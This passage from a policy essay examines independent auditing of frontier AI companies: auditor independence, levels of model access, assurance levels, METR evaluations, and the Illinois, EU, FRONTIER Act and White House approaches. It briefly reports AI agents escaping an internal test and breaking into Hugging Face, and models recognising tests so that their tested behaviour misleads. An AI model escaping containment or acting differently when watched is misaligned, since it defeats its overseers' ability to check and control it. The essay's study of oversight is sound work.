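*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper also proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties to AI companies and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Accreditation alone would probably achieve little, given that Gujarat's auditors were certified too. The oversight body would need to recheck a sample of audits, which requires access to the same confidential records the auditors used.

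In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license several private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits. Each AI company would buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules, monitor the company and penalize violations. Hadfield and Clark hope competition will lead the regulators to invent better methods, including ones that use AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on their idea.

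Private regulators could compete on leniency. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and emissions-testing stations that fail cars lose customers. Hadfield and Clark argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the regulators would not compete on how well they achieve public goals, because the government would hold them all to the outcomes it had set. That could work for pollution, which a government can measure. But a lax regulator and a strict one might both go years without a catastrophe, so the government could not tell them apart by their results and would have to inspect how they work. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their model won't suit every situation.

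Auditors can also lose their independence by knowing a company too well. One analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the proposal "an absolute recipe for cultural capture," as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026).

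But an auditor who knows a company well may notice things that a newcomer would miss. In financial auditing, US law tries to balance independence and familiarity by requiring the lead partner on an audit to rotate while allowing the firm to stay. The evidence that this helps is mixed.

### What auditors need to see

An independent auditor can still know too little to reach a useful conclusion. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) criticize the black-box access that outside testers of leading models then had. With this access, testers can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. They cannot try every possible input, so they may find failures but cannot prove that there are none. If a developer knows the test questions, it can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. Testers also cannot study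 the model separately from the filters around it, so they may not know which of the two blocked a dangerous request. Models also increasingly identify inputs as possible tests, so their behavior in tests is a less reliable guide to their behavior elsewhere.

An auditor with access to the model's internals, known as white-box access, can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input will push the model toward a harmful answer. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by doing this on openly available models and then trying the same inputs on the closed ones. An auditor can also train the model further on a few harmful examples to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

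Examining a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. Black-box tests could produce many conversations in which it doesn't. Also finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal activity would be stronger evidence that the model won't pander in other conversations. Casper and colleagues caution that researchers are still developing methods for examining internals.

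They also want auditors to see company records, including code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. These records help auditors design better tests and trace a flaw to the decision that caused it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that, for a compliance audit, company records matter more than the model.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The company should not choose those people. A study of PwC's factory monitoring found that the accounting firm's audits missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

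*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly supports black-box testing, which shows how a system behaves, works on any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper treats this testing as the necessary minimum and leaves open when auditors need more. In a compliance audit, the answer depends on which promise the auditor is checking. Black-box tests might show whether a model refuses to help make a weapon, but not who can copy the model's weights.

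Access to a model's internals adds to companies' worries about leaks, because someone could steal the model itself. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine the internals without taking a copy. The company could let them run analyses remotely on its servers, or have them work on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Casper and colleagues add that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

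This reply is weakest for remote access, because some kinds of output would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and designing a system that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem. One method for protecting both sides' secrets has been tested with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

### How much confidence an audit can support

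Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much time and access the auditor gets. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through a remote connection, its written reasoning, some company information | Tests found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between what documents say and what staff do |
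| 2: Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, training and testing logs, decision records, staff interviews | The company followed its release rules for this model | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their internals, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception |
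| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described Level 1 as the best of current practice. They recommended Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought Level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and Level 4 by late 2027, if major investment began soon.

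A compliance audit needs at least Level 2, because an auditor at Level 1 relies largely on the company's own account of what its staff do. The audit should also cover the whole company, because a developer's public model may be well protected while its staff use a more dangerous one internally. A favorable report on the public model alone could then give false reassurance. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, escaped from an internal test.

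METR's published evaluations show how much access companies have given in practice. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it sent the company an "assurance checklist" about matters METR could not observe. The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). For GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a version it called "railfree," the model's unedited reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire. That is roughly Level 1 access. In October 2026, METR reported that two outside researchers with three weeks of deeper access had found several gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

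The companies have kept some control over what METR publishes. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR's GPT-5 report left out details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR listed these omissions publicly and wrote that none had affected the conclusions.

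METR's openness about these terms helps people judge its reports, but readers still have to trust that nothing important is missing. Amodei's proposal would give evaluators more freedom. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings just because they were unfavorable. Edwards expects commercial and political interests to influence redactions anyway. An outside body, such as an "auditor of auditors", would reduce that risk if it could read the full report and rule on disputed redactions.

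## Whether the law should require audits

Anthropic could cancel its yearly compliance audit by amending its policy, as it did when it withdrew its unilateral commitment in February 2026. A legal mandate would remove that option and would also cover developers that have never promised an audit. Illinois has enacted a mandate, and a stricter bill is before Congress, but the White House prefers voluntary promises.

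### From California to Illinois

California came close to requiring audits in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits of developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security.

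An early version of California's next attempt, SB 53, would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. The law does require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's legislators also dropped an audit clause from the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December.

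SB 53 did not assign any outsider to check companies' compliance, so the Midas Project could rely only on public documents when it accused OpenAI of a violation over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Illinois went further with SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026. The law firm Cooley says it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computational operations. From January 1, 2028, an auditor must judge each year whether the company has substantially complied with the act, assess its internal controls and identify any material deviations. The act requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so the audit has to cover those too.

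Illinois requires auditors to have relevant expertise and to be free of certain conflicts of interest. In California, one bill, SB 813, concerns standards for private bodies that would verify AI systems, and another, AB 1405, would create a state register of AI auditors.

### How the main texts compare

The European Union has focused on outside testing of models. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. But the companies themselves assess whether they are following their safety frameworks.

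The main federal proposal in the United States is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House in July 2026. The bill has two tiers.

| Text and status | Who it covers | Compliance or adequacy | Independence rule | Access | Publication | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Compliance | No conflicts of interest of specified kinds | Internal controls and governance | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Attorney general enforces | January 2028 |
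| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, tied to a binding law) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks | Neither: outside tests of models | Independent, qualified evaluators | Enough model access, information and time to run the tests | Summaries, where needed to limit risk | For breaching the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
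| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Compliance | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; the fee cannot depend on the result | All necessary records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation per day | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Adequacy | Government license, which requires independence from the AI industry | All necessary records, staff and systems | As above, but officials can challenge redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day | One year after a licensed assessor has capacity |
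| White House accord (voluntary) | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Whether controls operate "as intended" | "Independent," with no definition | Undefined | Undefined; the auditor reports to a board committee | None | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of these texts that would require both a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment. It is also the least certain to take effect. President Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it is enacted first.

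### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had substantially complied with their own frameworks. The auditor would describe any material deviation and the company's reasons for it, and the lead auditor would sign the report. A company could protect its secrets by making the auditor work on its premises and by restricting note-taking.

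The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every framework and review them yearly, so a company would find it harder to pass an audit by promising little. It could still rewrite a promise, but it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days of any significant change.

This tier's weakness is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. The bill forbids fees that depend on the result, but the auditor would still want next year's contract, as Gujarat's factory auditors did.

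The second tier adds an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department would license to assess AI developers. A very large developer would have to hire an IVO to assess it continuously and report at least every six months. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, including for models used only inside the company.

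Each report would go to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The process would then run as follows:

1. Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
2. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the government a summary of the findings and that opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

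If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend a model's development or use for up to 45 days under a provisional order, then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

Very large developers would also choose and pay their own IVO, but the government would have more ways to catch a lenient one. It could order a second assessment to reproduce the findings, much as engineers rechecked readings in Gujarat. The government would have to revoke an IVO's license if it found that models the IVO had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had flagged the problem and the company had not fixed it. This would make leniency risky, although the government might discover the problem only after an accident.

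The standard is hard to apply. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Two honest IVOs could weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic quite differently. The bill also sets no fine for failing an assessment, although the regulations could make some corrections mandatory. Its fines in this tier are for conduct such as refusing access or misleading the government.

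### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord that calls for four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outsider check it independently, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

The outside reviewer can be an "independent external auditor or evaluator," according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). An evaluator who tests a model may never look at how executives approved its release. The reviewer determines whether controls are "operating as intended," but the company decides what it intends, so a weak filter that works as designed would pass.

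The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor by December 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will check those controls. Hiring auditors first could help if they influence the standards, but they could also end up approving standards they helped to write.

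The accord also doesn't settle what an auditor may see or whether the public will learn the result. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump told reporters AI companies should police themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but agrees that it leaves questions open. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

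### What companies support and what they do

Anthropic has taken the most consistent position on mandates. It judged that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed the drawbacks, and it endorsed SB 53 and SB 315. It has also promised an audit of its own compliance. However, Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's separate plan to admit outside evaluators will create meaningful oversight.

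OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level, but has since endorsed Illinois's SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER Act. Its support for the Illinois law is better evidence that it changed its mind, because the federal bill would also limit state regulation, which OpenAI has long wanted. Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the accord, has also helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI has given METR's researchers deep access, but its framework still does not promise a compliance audit.

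A company that supports mandatory audits but doesn't volunteer for one isn't necessarily hypocritical. If it volunteers alone, only it bears the cost and the embarrassment, whereas a law would apply to its rivals too. But the largest developers could easily afford to be audited before a law requires it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. Such a body could write the detailed standards that auditors lack, and its members would understand the technology. But they would be setting the standards for their own audits, so the body could not replace an independent check. Google DeepMind's framework does not firmly commit the company to any outside review.

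Meta has been more resistant. It opposed SB 1047 and has paid for political campaigns against stricter state AI laws. It also refused to sign the EU's code, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. It did sign the White House accord, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "a start."

xAI's record is mixed. Elon Musk, its founder, supported SB 1047 in 2024, when most of the industry was against it. xAI later signed the safety chapter of the EU's code but not the others. However, it did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey about its safety practices, and outsiders know little about how it follows its own framework.

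The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, sees outside assessment as a complement to companies' internal processes. Few supporters of audits would object to that, since an auditor needs good internal records to check. The disagreement is over whether a company should be able to decline an audit.

### Objections to a mandate

Trade groups argue that a mandate is premature because there are few qualified auditors and no settled standards. Both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require auditors to follow generally accepted practices, but hardly any exist for frontier AI. A company could satisfy the law by hiring a firm that does not know what to look for, and the public might trust the result.

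This objection is much stronger against adequacy assessments than against compliance audits, which can often rely on dates and records. The laws allow time to prepare. Illinois gave companies almost 18 months, and the FRONTIER Act's second tier would not begin until a year after a licensed IVO had room for a client. Congress's auditors would report annually on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were. Waiting for the profession to mature might not work, since few firms will train specialists for clients who can refuse to be audited. Six companies have now agreed to hire an auditor within weeks, so it is hard for them to argue that none will be available in 2028.

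The shortage could still lead to bad compromises. To attract IVOs, the FRONTIER Act would protect them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they committed willful misconduct. Firms might be unable to get insurance without this protection, but it would also remove one reason to be careful.

Investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz worry about the cost, especially for start-ups. The thresholds largely address this, since the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit would apply only to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. Brundage and his coauthors expect a moderately deep audit to cost roughly $1 million. Three annual audits at that price would total 0.3% of the $1 billion. For a company at the $10 billion threshold, even $5 million a year would be 0.15%. These figures leave out staff time and legal risk. Cooley warns that audit reports could become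 "roadmaps for regulators." That is a drawback for companies, but to the extent that the reports reveal actual violations, informing regulators is also a purpose of the audit.

Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, care more about delay than money. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has argued that slowing AI leads to deaths that AI would have prevented. If AI cures diseases, a month's delay could do great harm. But neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act would make a company wait for a clean audit before releasing a model. Audits could still slow a company indirectly, by taking up engineers' time or exposing a problem it had to fix. Only an emergency order under the federal bill would stop a model outright, and that would require an imminent catastrophic risk.

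Companies also fear conflicting state rules. The three state laws so far have much in common, and only Illinois requires audits, so there is little conflict yet. It would become a serious problem if ten states each required an audit with its own format and deadlines. States could avoid much of this by accepting one another's audits.

The FRONTIER Act would solve the problem by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in outside auditing, safety disclosure and incident reporting. It is unclear whether the word "new" would leave the Illinois law in force. If not, the country would exchange an enacted mandate for one that depends on a federal department writing rules and licensing IVOs on time. The department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the audits to a smaller developer that found a cheap way to build a dangerous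 model. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

Finally, opponents argue that audits would make the United States lose its lead over China, because American companies would bear a burden that Chinese companies escape. The burden would be unequal, since American auditors are unlikely to gain access to DeepSeek. But audits would take up a tiny share of the companies' budgets and would not require them to delay releases. An audit that found weak protection of model weights could even help preserve the lead by making theft less likely. The argument would be stronger against a law that required approval before each release.

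### What Americans think

The public favors outside checks, at least in general terms. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. They asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

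In the same survey, 72% said that independent experts should conduct safety tests and evaluations of AI systems. The question was about testing AI systems, not checking whether companies keep their promises, and it did not mention costs or who would pay the experts. The survey came before the Hugging Face break-in and the Illinois law.
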